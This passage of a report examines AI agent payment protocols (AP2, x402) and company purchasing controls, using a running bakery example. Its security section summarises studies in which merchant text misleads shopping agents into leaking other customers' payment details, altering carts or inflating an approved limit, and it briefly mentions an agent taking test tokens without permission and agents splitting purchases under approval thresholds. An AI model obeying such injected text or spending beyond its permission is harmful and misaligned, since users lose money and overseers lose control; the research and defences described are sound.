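Neither printer can help, because each sees only its own order, but the wallet can, because both token requests refer to the same open mandate. If the owner allows only one card, both requests will normally go through the same wallet. Under AP2, wallets, card networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, even though they are the companies best placed to enforce the rule.

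*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examines the related problem of replay, in which somebody submits the same signed purchase again. The paper notes that agents are meant to use mandates outside any continuing session with the user, so there may be nobody watching when a mandate is resubmitted. Its remedy is to attach a number that works only once, which adds only about 3.8 milliseconds. This check doesn't by itself stop an agent from signing two different purchases under one open mandate.

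Some tasks do need repeated payments. For these, an open mandate can state how often the agent may pay and set a total budget. The wallet then applies a simple rule:

new payment + earlier payments under this mandate ≤ budget.

If the bakery sets a $300 advertising budget and the agent has already spent $240, the wallet should refuse a further $70 payment because it would bring the total to $310. This requires a running total, like the one subagents need when they share a budget. AP2 requires the tracking but doesn't specify which company keeps the total when several are involved.

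The budget also covers only one mandate, so an owner who signs several has to make the budgets add up to $500, as with Stripe's per-provider limits. AP2 recommends that agents give users a way to see and manage all their active mandates, which would help.

### Delegation and disputes

AP2 version 0.2 leaves out two difficult matters, one of which is delegation between agents. Its designers think a shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another agent, but the specification doesn't explain how. The bakery's main agent therefore can't use its $300 advertising mandate to give the advertising subagent a smaller one that every shop would recognise. Instead, the owner can sign a separate open mandate for each agent that needs to pay, or have the main agent make every purchase. Separate mandates add a fingerprint check at each handover, which is tedious for a long chain, but the owner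 would at least know that another agent is about to get money.

The other is the handling of disputes. AP2 describes how to verify the mandates and receipts afterwards and confirm that they belong together. It doesn't cover how long companies must keep them, how someone can obtain them or how the evidence determines the outcome.

These omissions matter because the records may be split among several companies. The wallet and the card network may have the payment mandate, but the checkout mandate comes from the shopping agent or the merchant. If the bakery complains that it received the wrong flyers, the card network needs a record from the agent's supplier or the printer, and either might lose money by handing it over. AP2's designers acknowledge that an automatic way to request the checkout mandate would be useful.

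*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) identifies further gaps. Data-deletion rules can require companies to destroy evidence needed for a dispute. A mandate can also list an online marketplace as the seller without identifying the business that set the price and supplied the goods. If the bakery's owner permits purchases from a marketplace instead of a named printer, the agent could buy from any printer that sells there, and the records might not show which one was responsible.

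### Authorised but badly chosen

Even complete and valid records do not show whether the agent chose well. Wagman argues that authorising an agent to spend does not authorise it to judge, and imagines one with $5,000 to arrange a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend, a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and a fare without checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

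The bakery could have the same problem with a $48 order. The flyers might come from the right printer, on time and within the limit, but on paper so thin that they fall apart in the rain. A signature proves that the owner set certain conditions and that a certain key signed the purchase, but not that the agent understood what the flyers were for.

Wagman wants mandates to include the customer's priorities and the situations in which the agent has to ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 could support some of this, because anyone can define a new type of condition if they supply a procedure that a computer can follow to check it. Merchants and wallets also have to support the new type. A cart could easily show whether a ticket is refundable. "Near the beach" would need to be defined as a distance, and "good value" probably can't be turned into a fixed rule.

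Conflicts of interest are another reason to keep the two kinds of authority apart. OpenAI isn't taking a share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch. But if an agent's supplier later earns fees or advertising revenue from merchants, the agent could favour the merchants that pay most without exceeding any limit in the mandate. Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty like the one financial advisers owe their clients, with disclosure of paid influence. Who should bear the loss when an authorised purchase turns out badly is a separate legal question.

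### Security tests

Security researchers have focused on what happens before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested AP2's process for purchases with the user present and found that malicious text could influence the agent's reasoning, although the mandates protected the transaction once it was signed. The test covered only ten trials of a single shopping task on one Google model.

A much larger test followed in September 2026. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) built 1,544 scenarios in which the user and the agent's supplier are honest but a merchant can put misleading text in product listings. They tested three kinds of attack on small Gemini models of the type AP2's sample agents use by default.

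| Result of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent looked up another customer's payment methods | 90% |
| The final cart differed from what the user had been shown | 56% |
| The agent chose a dearer product because of a false claim about the goods | 73.3% |

The lookups exposed descriptions such as a card's brand and last four digits, not full card numbers. They happened before a cart existed, so no condition in a mandate could have stopped them.

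The false claims are the hardest to defend against. They contain no command, so training a model to ignore commands from strangers doesn't help. The cart also matches the listing, and every signature is valid. This attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, but it succeeded only 1.2% of the time against a model from another company. Louck and colleagues conclude that developers can probably train models to resist it, though shoppers cannot check whether their agent's model was trained this way.

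AP2's designers respond that the conditions in a mandate limit the damage. If the owner allows $50 and the agent buys worse flyers at $50 instead of good ones at $40, the bakery loses about $10, not its whole bank balance. This is a real advantage over giving an agent an ordinary card.

However, the protection exists only if someone fills in the conditions. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the conditions empty, while the sample agent for purchases with the user absent sets a price range and a list of sellers. When the user is present, the final safeguard is the user, who sees the total on the screen but may never see the cheaper product that the agent rejected.

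The same researchers built a defence that ties each lookup of payment methods to the customer who started the session, compares the cart with the listing, and asks the user about spending that their instructions didn't clearly allow. In their tests, it blocked the first two attacks in the table without stopping any legitimate purchase. It doesn't try to judge the merchant's text and can't identify false claims about a product, so it sends the more expensive purchase to the user for confirmation. These extra questions are unnecessary if the user has stated a budget.

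Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 across five ways of setting up the software. They scored each threat by averaging a standard severity rating and a rating for risks specific to agents, then multiplying by 0.97 because the attacks had been demonstrated only in tests. Feeding an agent misleading information before it drafts a mandate was rated 8.3 and 6.5, for a final score of 7.2 out of 10. Eight threats reached 7.0, the threshold for "high", in at least one setup. Reusing a mandate scored just below that threshold, at 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several working at once. The scores are for setups without added defences, and they measure how serious the threats are, not how often they will happen.

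In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50 but ends up approving an $80 limit. The shopping agent has a subagent that is meant to flag mandates that exceed the user's request, but a software update has loosened its instructions. The merchant claims that a $50 purchase needs up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool omits the restriction on who may receive the money. The approval screen shows the $80 limit and the lack of a recipient restriction, but presents both as routine. The user sees no warning and approves, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

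The signature is genuine, the screen shows everything, and the user has personally approved the limit, so the failure is one of human attention as well as software. Advance approval may be especially vulnerable to this kind of failure because a limit is more abstract than a price. A customer who sees "$80" at a checkout knows what they are about to pay, but may dismiss "up to $80" as a technicality.

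Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, clearly indicate when the seller is unrestricted, and reject any limit above the one the user set. The last check needs a reliable copy of the user's original limit. If the agent supplies that number, an attacker could change it too, so it would be safest for the bakery's owner to type "$50" directly into the trusted surface.

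All this evidence comes from tests, not from losses by real customers. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to examine, so they built their own. But Louck and colleagues reproduced the false-claim attack on Google's consumer assistant, which suggests the weakness isn't limited to sample software. It is unknown how often merchants would try such attacks, or how many attacks banks and marketplaces would catch.

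### Signed records as evidence

Supporters of signed mandates can reasonably reply that an ordinary checkout proves even less. Luitel describes an agent that is told to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it, and orders it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's supplier can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task, as The Conversation's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains.

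An ordinary access token makes this worse, because the customer may have approved it weeks earlier for a different purpose. The shop sees a valid token and cannot tell that today's instruction was only to look. Luitel argues that good evidence would link the user's account, the particular agent and the task, and that some system would have to check the task's limits before each action.

AP2 provides much of this. In the shirt example, the customer would never have signed a mandate to buy, so a shop that required one would refuse the order. In the flyer example, the records would show what the owner allowed, what the agent signed and what the printer agreed to deliver. They couldn't show that the paper was a poor choice, but the bakery and the printer would have only that left to argue about. In an ordinary checkout, they might first have to argue about whether anyone had authorised the order.

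Better evidence of what a customer approved can help the merchant instead of the customer. In the camera demonstration, the signed mandate would show that the user approved $80, and the merchant could use it to defend the charge. A customer who had only asked an agent for a $50 camera, and signed nothing, might find it easier to dispute the charge. If customers are to be held to what they sign, the wording of the approval screen matters as much as the cryptography behind it.

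A mandate also restrains an agent only where shops and wallets require one. An agent with a browser and a stored card can still use a normal checkout. If the bakery's owner wants the $50 limit to hold, they should give the agent access to the wallet but not the card number.

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, when it released version 0.2 in April 2026. Two alliance working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are continuing the work. The specification now permits wallets to reject overlapping mandates but does not require them to. Changing one word to make this a requirement would mean that wallets, and not only the agent, enforce the rule against reuse.

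## Paying for each request without an account

Some things agents use, such as a weather forecast or one answer from a language model, cost less than a cent, which is less than the fees on a card payment. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that lets software pay for each request as it makes it. The buyer needs no card and no account with the seller, so the seller may never learn who is buying.

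### From price to delivery

An x402 payment normally uses a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Stablecoins move on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. A wallet is software that holds the secret key to the tokens, and whoever controls the key can spend them. In *Who’s Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) traced x402 payments for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs and found that 99.6% of their value was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle.

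The protocol's name comes from an old web status code. A web server answers each request with a number, such as 404 for a missing page. In 1997 the web's engineers reserved 402, "Payment Required", for a time when paying for web pages would be routine. As Visa explains, fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, so websites relied on advertising. Newer blockchains can settle a transfer for a fraction of a cent.

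Suppose the bakery's agent wants to know what people nearby are searching for, and a data service sells each answer for $0.004. Documentation from Circle and from Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, describes the sequence:

1. The agent requests the data as it would request any web page.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the tokens it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move $0.004 to that address. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
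4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
6. The server delivers the data with a confirmation of payment.

The exchange takes a few seconds. Each authorisation names one recipient and one amount, works only once and expires after five minutes by default, according to *x402*, a guide from the payment software company Spark. A dishonest facilitator therefore can't redirect the money or take more.

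Sellers use accounts largely to know whom to bill and whether the customer has paid. In x402, the payment arrives with the request, so the data service needs only an address to receive it, and the agent needs a wallet with enough USDC. A seller can still require a login, but x402 doesn't require one.

### How $0.004 becomes $200

If the agent checks for new search terms every 52 seconds, it will make about 50,000 requests in a 30-day month. At $0.004 each, they will cost $200, or 40% of the bakery's budget, although no single payment would look worth reviewing. If the owner spent five seconds approving each one, it would take 69 hours.

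A faulty agent could spend the money much faster. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet that had paid the same address roughly 0.7 cents about three times a second for 52 days. At that rate the bakery's agent would spend $200 in under five hours. The ledger doesn't show whether an AI controlled that wallet, but no person was approving the payments.

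Hodge points out that such payments are too small to reach nearly any value threshold but numerous enough to exceed nearly every count threshold. An alert for purchases over $100 would never go off for the bakery, while an alert for more than 50 purchases a day would go off every day. A limit on total spending works better. If the limit were $50, the wallet would refuse the agent's 12,501st request.

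Settlement costs also affect what records exist. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* lists a price of $0.001 per blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 each month. The data service would pay $49 to collect the bakery's $200. It could avoid most of that fee by combining thousands of payments into one transaction, an option that both Coinbase and Circle offer. The public ledger would then show only the combined transfer, so an auditor would need the wallet's or facilitator's records to see each purchase.

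### Where someone can still refuse

Hodge writes that a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue has "nowhere to sit" between the agent's signature and the facilitator's transfer. That is true of the basic protocol, but several parties can set limits before a payment or refuse to process it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can refuse | Whether they must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who funds the wallet | The balance and past payments | To add money | No |
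| Wallet software | Amount and recipient before signing | Any payment that breaks its rules | x402 requires no rules |
| Facilitator | Both addresses and the amount, across many sellers | To verify or settle a payment | x402 requires no screening, though sanctions law can |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its token on the ledger | Transfers involving addresses it has blocked | When a lawful order requires it |
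| Exchange | The customer's identity, deposits and withdrawals | The customer or the transfer | Most large markets require identity checks |

The simplest control is how much money the owner puts in the wallet. If it holds $50, the agent can't spend more than that from it, which makes a wallet safer than a card without a limit. This protection fails if the wallet refills itself or the agent can reach another one, as the OpenAI agent did when it took test tokens without permission. Coinbase says an agent using its accounts can access only the money a user assigns to it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June 2026 Coinbase was still promising to let users set exact spending rules "soon".

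Wallet software can apply finer rules because it handles each payment before the money moves. Spark recommends a budget, a cap on how often the agent can pay and a list of approved recipients. The list also protects against a hijacked server that substitutes a thief's address, but it stops the agent from buying from sellers the owner has never heard of, and being able to do that is much of x402's appeal. Fachler's *x402 on Stellar* describes wallets whose spending limits are part of a program on the blockchain. Such a limit can hold even if a malicious page misleads the agent, as long as the agent isn't authorized to change it.

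Facilitators see payments to many sellers, so they could notice patterns that no single seller would. Coinbase declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses, and Circle screens both parties in one of its two services. These checks concern addresses and don't reveal the buyer's name to the seller. Sellers can also verify payments themselves instead of using a facilitator, but a few facilitators handle most of the traffic. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest accounted for 63.5% of x402 payments on Base. Screening by that company would cover most honest buyers but wouldn't stop a seller determined to avoid it.

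Circle, which issues USDC, can stop an address from sending or receiving it anywhere, so a blocked buyer can't get around the block by changing facilitators. In the US, the GENIUS Act of 2025, due to take effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. But someone has to identify the address first, and a series of $0.004 payments is unlikely to attract attention. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) observes that payments on Base also depend on Coinbase, which controls that network.

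The exchange is the most likely place to find a real name. Spark notes that people who turn ordinary money into stablecoins generally still go through an identity check. The data service would see only an address, but investigators could trace it to the exchange and ask who funded it. Tracing is harder if the tokens pass through many wallets. An agent that sells services through x402 can also pay for its purchases from its earnings, without anyone using an exchange.

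### Checking the volume figures

Spark, citing Coinbase, reports 165 million transactions worth about $50 million by April 2026. The Defiant reports more than 160 million transactions, citing the company's first-quarter earnings disclosure. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Opens Services Marketplace for Agentic Commerce* gives the same $50 million from a company press release. It prints "165,000 transactions", but this is almost certainly an error, since the average payment would then be about $300.

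Coinbase's documentation gives lower totals, more than 100 million transactions and $28 million, because it covers only the company's own facilitator on the Base and Solana blockchains. The number of agents is less certain. PYMNTS reports 480,000, while Spark reports 69,000 but counts only those active in the previous 30 days.

By September 2026, Hodge had counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains since x402's launch. If that count is comparable with Coinbase's, the number of payments rose by about a fifth in five months, while their value rose by only 5%. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, another analysis firm, counted about 138.5 million on Base alone by the end of September. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) adds that 87% of these payments were between 0.01 and 10 cents. However, TFTC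 reports from earlier Chainalysis data that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value.

Bitquery's figure of $2.6 billion for August alone covers much more than x402 payments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised by this kind of signature. Bitquery counted all such transfers on five blockchains, and 88% of the money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains.

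Several measurements are meant to exclude test payments and self-dealing. Visa and the data firm Artemis calculated a total for 21 April, and Coinbase's figure from the same month can be checked directly against it.

| Measurement | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, as Spark reports it | To April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million |
| Visa and Artemis, without identified tests and self-dealing | To April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
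| Ling and colleagues, Base only | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| The same, without provably fictitious payments | September 2025 to June 2026 | 107.7 million | $20.3 million |
| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| The same, after screening | May 2025 to September 2026 | Not given | $25.6 million |

Visa and Artemis therefore count about two thirds of the payments in Coinbase's figure but only 30% of the value. By August their adjusted total had reached $19 million, and about 4,000 wallets accounted for roughly 90% of it, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

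Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and went. They called a payment fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if the money never left a closed group of wallets. By that definition, 21% of payments and 54% of the value were fictitious. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of one another. Another 64% of payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. Ling and colleagues didn't call these fictitious because some may come from real customers of a company that manages their wallets.

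Faking activity was cheap because facilitators paid the network fees, about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. Services also had a reason to fake it, since high activity counts raised them in public rankings. The largest sustained fall in activity came when the main facilitator started charging on 1 January 2026. Some of the biggest groups of wallets shut down that month, so the fee may not fully explain the fall.

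The $20.3 million in the table is an upper limit on independent purchases. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent buyers to services listed in Coinbase's directory. Sellers outside the directory may have received more, so the true figure is very uncertain.

Even a real purchase may come from an ordinary script. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, then estimated that agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of the rest, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. The estimate could be too low because Hodge assumed that agents pay varying prices, so the bakery's agent, which pays $0.004 every time, would count as a script.

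### Tiny payments and unidentified buyers

Supporters of x402 argue that it lets an agent pay without waiting for a person to open an account or enter billing details. The bakery could buy ten answers for four cents and never return. It would have no subscription to cancel, and the seller would hold no card details for a thief to steal. Fachler also describes how Cloudflare uses the protocol to let websites charge automated visitors instead of blocking them. A website could sell a single page even if one reader's payment wouldn't cover a card fee.

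The drawback is that a seller can't contact the buyer or tell whether two wallets belong to the same person. Banning a wallet address achieves little because anyone can create another for free. This hardly matters for search terms, but FintecDaily reports that the largest category of purchases in Chainalysis's data was the use of AI models. A supplier that notices a customer preparing a cyberattack can close the customer's account. Without accounts, the same person could return with a new wallet and spread the work across several wallets.

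Buyers also lose the protection of refunds and dispute resolution. Spark notes that x402 has neither built in, so an agent that pays for worthless data can't recover the money through the protocol. One bad answer costs the bakery $0.004, but an agent that doesn't notice the problem could keep buying until it has wasted the whole $200. Visa adds that when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, nobody has an established way to reverse a payment that went wrong.

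Defenders of payment without an account can fairly answer that sign-up forms never identified buyers well either, and that a public ledger leaves a better trail. Ling and colleagues linked one group of 337 wallets partly because the same source had put $40 or $50 into each. Facilitators could use similar methods to total the purchases of wallets that appear to share an owner. But a company that funds wallets for hundreds of separate customers produces the same pattern, and a careful criminal could fund each wallet from a different source.

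Sellers could instead decide whether to ask for identity based on what a product can do, since price is a poor guide to danger. The latest version of x402 allows extensions that carry compliance information, according to Spark. The x402 Foundation, which maintains the protocol under the non-profit Linux Foundation, could agree on a standard extension for this. Its members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe (Dautner, *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*, 2026), and PayPal joined its governing board in November (EconoTimes, *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation*, 2026). These companies already handle fraud and identity checks for ordinary payments. With a shared extension, a seller of computing power could require a verified buyer, while the data service could continue to sell search terms to anyone who pays $0.004.

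## Company purchasing controls

Employees who buy things for work spend the company's money, so most companies have someone else check the purchase. These checks are deliberate, unlike the accidental delay of filling in a form. Companies designed them assuming that several people handle each purchase and that important purchases are expensive, but neither is necessarily true when an AI agent does the buying.

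### What each control catches

Suppose the bakery has grown enough to employ a manager and a bookkeeper. The manager can approve purchases of up to $50, and the owner approves anything larger. The manager wants to order 1,000 flyers for $58, so the order needs the owner's approval. The bookkeeper checks that the printer is a real business before adding it to the list of suppliers. When the invoice arrives, the bookkeeper compares it with the order and the delivery note, so that the bakery doesn't pay for 1,000 flyers if only 800 came.

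| Control | Waste and fraud it can catch | Other problems it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves the request | Things nobody needs, or an order placed with a friend's company | A tool that would send customers' details to an unsuitable company |
| Larger sums need a more senior approver | Expensive mistakes | Long contracts, or legal promises that junior staff shouldn't make |
| Someone vets each new supplier | Fake companies, and fraudsters posing as real ones | Poor security, missing licences or insurance, sanctions |
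| Someone matches invoices to orders and deliveries | Overcharging, duplicate bills and missing goods | Unsafe substitutes, such as flour with traces of nuts |

Many of the problems in the last column have little to do with price. A $10 music track may be licensed for personal use only, so putting it in an advert would infringe copyright. A free analytics tool may copy customers' addresses to a company the bakery knows nothing about. The $20 machine in Zhu and Wang's example came with an administrator's credential. People sometimes notice such problems while checking something else, which is one reason to involve them in purchases.

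### One agent in three roles

CloudEagle's *Why Segregation of Duties Breaks* divides a purchase into requesting it, approving it and carrying it out. Separation of duties means nobody does all three for the same purchase. CloudEagle sells software that finds agents with conflicting permissions, so it benefits if companies think the problem is common.

A company can give an agent all three roles without deciding to. It might first let the agent write purchase requests, to save employees paperwork. Managers then tire of reviewing small requests, so the company lets the agent approve those below a threshold if the budget has room. Later it gives the agent a card so that orders don't have to wait for the bookkeeper. Each change saves time, but after the last one the agent can decide that the company needs something, approve the purchase and pay for it.

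Other companies lose the separation by accident, when an agent bypasses the employee screens that contain their approval routing.

The bakery's owner also held all three roles in 2016 but, unlike the agent, was spending their own money. Having a subagent approve the purchases wouldn't help much, because the main agent writes the subagent's instructions and could start another if the first refused.

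Companies can reply that whoever wrote the agent's rule approved these purchases by doing so. CloudEagle objects that separation of duties requires a person to authorise the transaction, not just the rule, because a rule written months ago can't anticipate every case. This requirement is too strict for small purchases. Companies have long let employees buy stationery without asking, and a person who had to approve every such purchase would soon stop reading the requests. The objection is stronger for a new supplier or an unusual purchase, which whoever wrote the rule probably didn't have in mind.

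CloudEagle also argues that auditors will find self-approval by an agent harder to detect, because the log shows one identity at every step. But a simple program can search for purchases with the same requester and approver, just as it can when an employee approves their own request. Detection is harder when an agent uses employees' logins, because the log might show that the manager requested a purchase and the bookkeeper approved it, although one agent did both. For payments, it helps to give the agent its own credential. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the financial technology company Mercury launched cards that do this, so agents no longer have to use a person's.

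### Forty purchases of $30

Suppose the owner tells the agent to ask before any purchase above $50. The agent buys photographs, fonts, advertising credit and software add-ons for $30 each. Because each purchase is below the threshold, the agent makes 40 of them without asking. It spends $1,200, which is $700 over the bakery's budget.

Employees sometimes split a large order into small ones to avoid approval. An agent could do the same, or produce the same result unintentionally, because many online services cost about $30. CloudEagle claims that a human reviewer would notice a run of purchases just below a threshold and that an agent checking rules would miss it. But the reviewer would need to see the whole list, and under the owner's rule nobody would show it to them, because no single purchase reaches the owner. A program instructed to add up the purchases could do so just as easily.

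Checking a running total against a firm limit stops an agent from overspending through many small purchases. If the limit is $500 and each purchase is $30, the agent can make 16 purchases, for $480, but the payment system refuses the 17th, which would bring the total to $510.

The owner may want to hear from the agent before the money has nearly gone. They could require approval whenever

new purchase + purchases since the last approval > $150.

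The first five purchases come to exactly $150, so the sixth triggers a question to the owner. If the owner approves the purchase, the count restarts from zero, and the next question comes at the 12th. Combined with the $500 limit, this rule would interrupt the owner twice, compared with 16 times if they had to approve every purchase.

The total has to cover all suppliers and subagents together, as with Stripe's provider limits and the bakery's divided budget. Limiting spending by calendar month leaves a different gap, because an agent could spend $480 on 31 January and another $480 on 1 February. A limit on spending over any 30-day period would prevent that.

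### Buying by use

Companies used to buy much of their software under annual contracts. Because these contracts were large, a senior approver had to sign off, and in larger companies a lawyer read the terms and a security team asked where the data would go. Much of this review concerned matters other than price.

A service that charges by use may never prompt a purchasing review. If a bakery's AI agent adds a chatbot that costs five cents per answer and answers 200 questions a day, the bakery pays $10 a day, or $3,650 a year. If the bakery reviewed every contract above $1,000, it would review an annual subscription at $3,650 but not the five-cent charges, even though customers would be telling the chatbot about their allergies, which is health information that the bakery should protect.

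Some companies in the payments business want this kind of buying to become normal. When Mastercard (2026) announced a payment service for agents, Don Gossen of Nevermined called metered pricing the business model of AI agents. Joe Lau of Alchemy predicted that most transactions would be between machines, for things "too small to bother a human with". Nevermined and Alchemy are partners in the service and would gain from more such payments.

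Paying by use lets a small business like the bakery try the chatbot for a day, spend $10 and stop, whereas an annual contract would commit it to $3,650. But companies need a separate rule for when to review the decision to start using a supplier. A company could require a review before the first payment to any new supplier, or when the projected annual cost passes the old contract threshold. It could also require one whenever a supplier will receive customers' data, even if the service is free.

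### Limits, approvers, supplier lists and virtual cards

The table applies each remedy to the 40 purchases of $30.

| Remedy | Effect on the 40 purchases | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running total of $500 | Stops the 17th | A cheap purchase that is unsafe or unlawful |
| Separate approver for every purchase | 40 requests for approval | Problems that a tired approver overlooks |
| List of approved suppliers | Stops purchases from anyone else | Overspending with approved suppliers |
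| Single-use virtual cards of $30 | None, if the agent can get 40 cards | Wrong purchases, and too many cards |

Of these, only a separate approver can ask whether the company should buy an item at all. To be independent, the approver needs their own login, the original request as well as the agent's summary of it, and the power to withhold payment. CloudEagle advises companies that can't separate every duty to start by separating the approval of a purchase from carrying it out. The agent could then still choose what to request but couldn't release the money.

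People can't usefully approve every action, so CloudEagle would let agents act alone when an action is inexpensive, low-risk and easy to reverse. For example, an agent may cancel an inactive employee's software licence if the employee has no active projects and the licence costs less than $50 a month, but it may not remove access that belongs to a sensitive role. These criteria are better than a price threshold alone. CloudEagle also recommends recording whether a person authorised each action or the agent acted alone, so that an auditor can later tell which.

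Lists of approved suppliers address some of the problems that spending limits miss, because someone checks each supplier before the agent can pay it. But adding suppliers is slow, and an agent that can compare hundreds of them is much less useful if it can buy from only five. Reviewers also have to approve each supplier for a specific use, because a host that is fine for the bakery's public menu may be a poor place to store customers' allergies. Software tools that run on the company's own computers need further checks.

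A virtual card is a card number that a company issues for a particular use, without a plastic card. Mastercard's *Accounts payable solutions* describes virtual cards with their own spending limits and supplier restrictions, along with data that helps software match payments to the company's accounts. A bakery could issue one that pays only a single print shop, up to $58, and expires on Friday, so a thief couldn't use the number after that.

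The payment company Corpay lets approved agents create virtual cards within the controls that a business already uses for such cards, according to Bacudo's *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (2026). Corpay, which sells the cards, argues that issuing a card for one defined purpose allows automation without giving up control (The Paypers, *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI driven payments*). This holds for each card, but an agent with 40 cards limited to $30 each could still spend $1,200. A company that lets an agent create cards needs to cap their combined total.

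Card expiry prevents a free trial from turning into monthly charges to the card, but it doesn't necessarily end the contract. If the agent agreed to a year's service, the supplier may still be able to demand the money. If a service bills for usage at the end of the month, the card may also expire before the bill is due.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy. Card companies now offer agents anything from single-use cards to recurring budgets. For the bakery, single-use cards would suit the flyers, while advertising needs a monthly budget. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources* (2026) argues that agents don't need their own money. Instead, the company would keep its money in one place and give the agent permission to spend it, limited by amount,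 recipient and purpose. Software can check a payment's amount and recipient, but its purpose, such as whether it is for the ordering site, is harder to verify.

### Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines

On 10 June 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for agents that make many small payments on behalf of businesses. In the announcement's example, the owner of a flower shop asks an agent to set up an online shop within a fixed budget, and the agent buys a web address, hosting, images and checkout pages.

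Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* explains the steps with a coffee shop that wants to promote itself online:

1. The agent finds suppliers for photographs, writing, a web address and hosting. It gives the business one plan with an estimated budget.
2. The business approves the plan by setting a spending limit. It can pay by card, stablecoin or credit, and a program on a blockchain records the approval.
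3. The agent buys the services without asking again. It pays with digital vouchers that suppliers can verify.
4. Each supplier combines its vouchers and submits them for payment. Mastercard guarantees that the supplier gets paid.

Mastercard's service keeps a version of separation of duties, because the agent requests and buys but the business approves. Mastercard also gives each agent an identifying credential, and software enforces the spending limit. The business gets one plan instead of dozens of small requests, so it may actually read the plan, as Claude Code users seem to do with theirs.

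The protection this gives depends on what the approval covers. Suppose the bakery approves a plan with $60 for a named photographer, and the agent later buys $60 of pictures from a stranger. The total hasn't changed, so a spending limit alone would allow it. Mastercard doesn't say in its description whether the agent would have to ask again. A business could reduce the risk by approving the plan's suppliers and purposes along with the limit, and requiring the agent to ask again if a supplier or purpose changes.

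Mastercard's payment guarantee protects the seller but gives the buyer no assurance that the photographs were any good. A seller who is sure of being paid may also have less reason to query a strange order. Matching is harder too if a supplier combines 500 small charges into one payment, because the bookkeeper then needs the individual vouchers to compare with what the agent ordered. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Amex Turn B2B Payments Into a Living Control Layer* (2026) reports that Mastercard and American Express are building spending rules, supplier checks and invoice data into business payments. That could let software do some of the bookkeeper's matching.

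*AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a tool for small advertising campaigns, built on the x402 protocol, that Mastercard showed in October. In the demonstration, a maker of granola bars gives an agent $400 for a social media campaign, which covers images, music and a script as well as the advertising itself. Mastercard's head of product told Roberts that x402 can carry card payments as well as stablecoins, so a business could use it with the limits on its existing cards. The job now takes minutes instead of hours, but the owner no longer chooses the music, a step at which they might have read the licence.

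Mastercard has an interest in how companies solve these problems. It is competing with Visa to set the rules for who may authorise an agent's payments, according to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

### How far companies let agents buy unattended

No public survey or audit seems to measure how often companies let agents buy things without a person's approval. Most of the evidence comes from product launches, which show what companies can do but not how many do it. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reported in November that Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate offer company cards that agents can use to pay suppliers, book travel and buy supplies.

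In a Visa pilot with the billing companies BILL and Billtrust, agents start and complete payments of business invoices without a person authenticating them, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). This doesn't necessarily remove human approval of the purchase, because a manager may have approved the order weeks earlier. In that case, the agent takes over only the bookkeeper's job.

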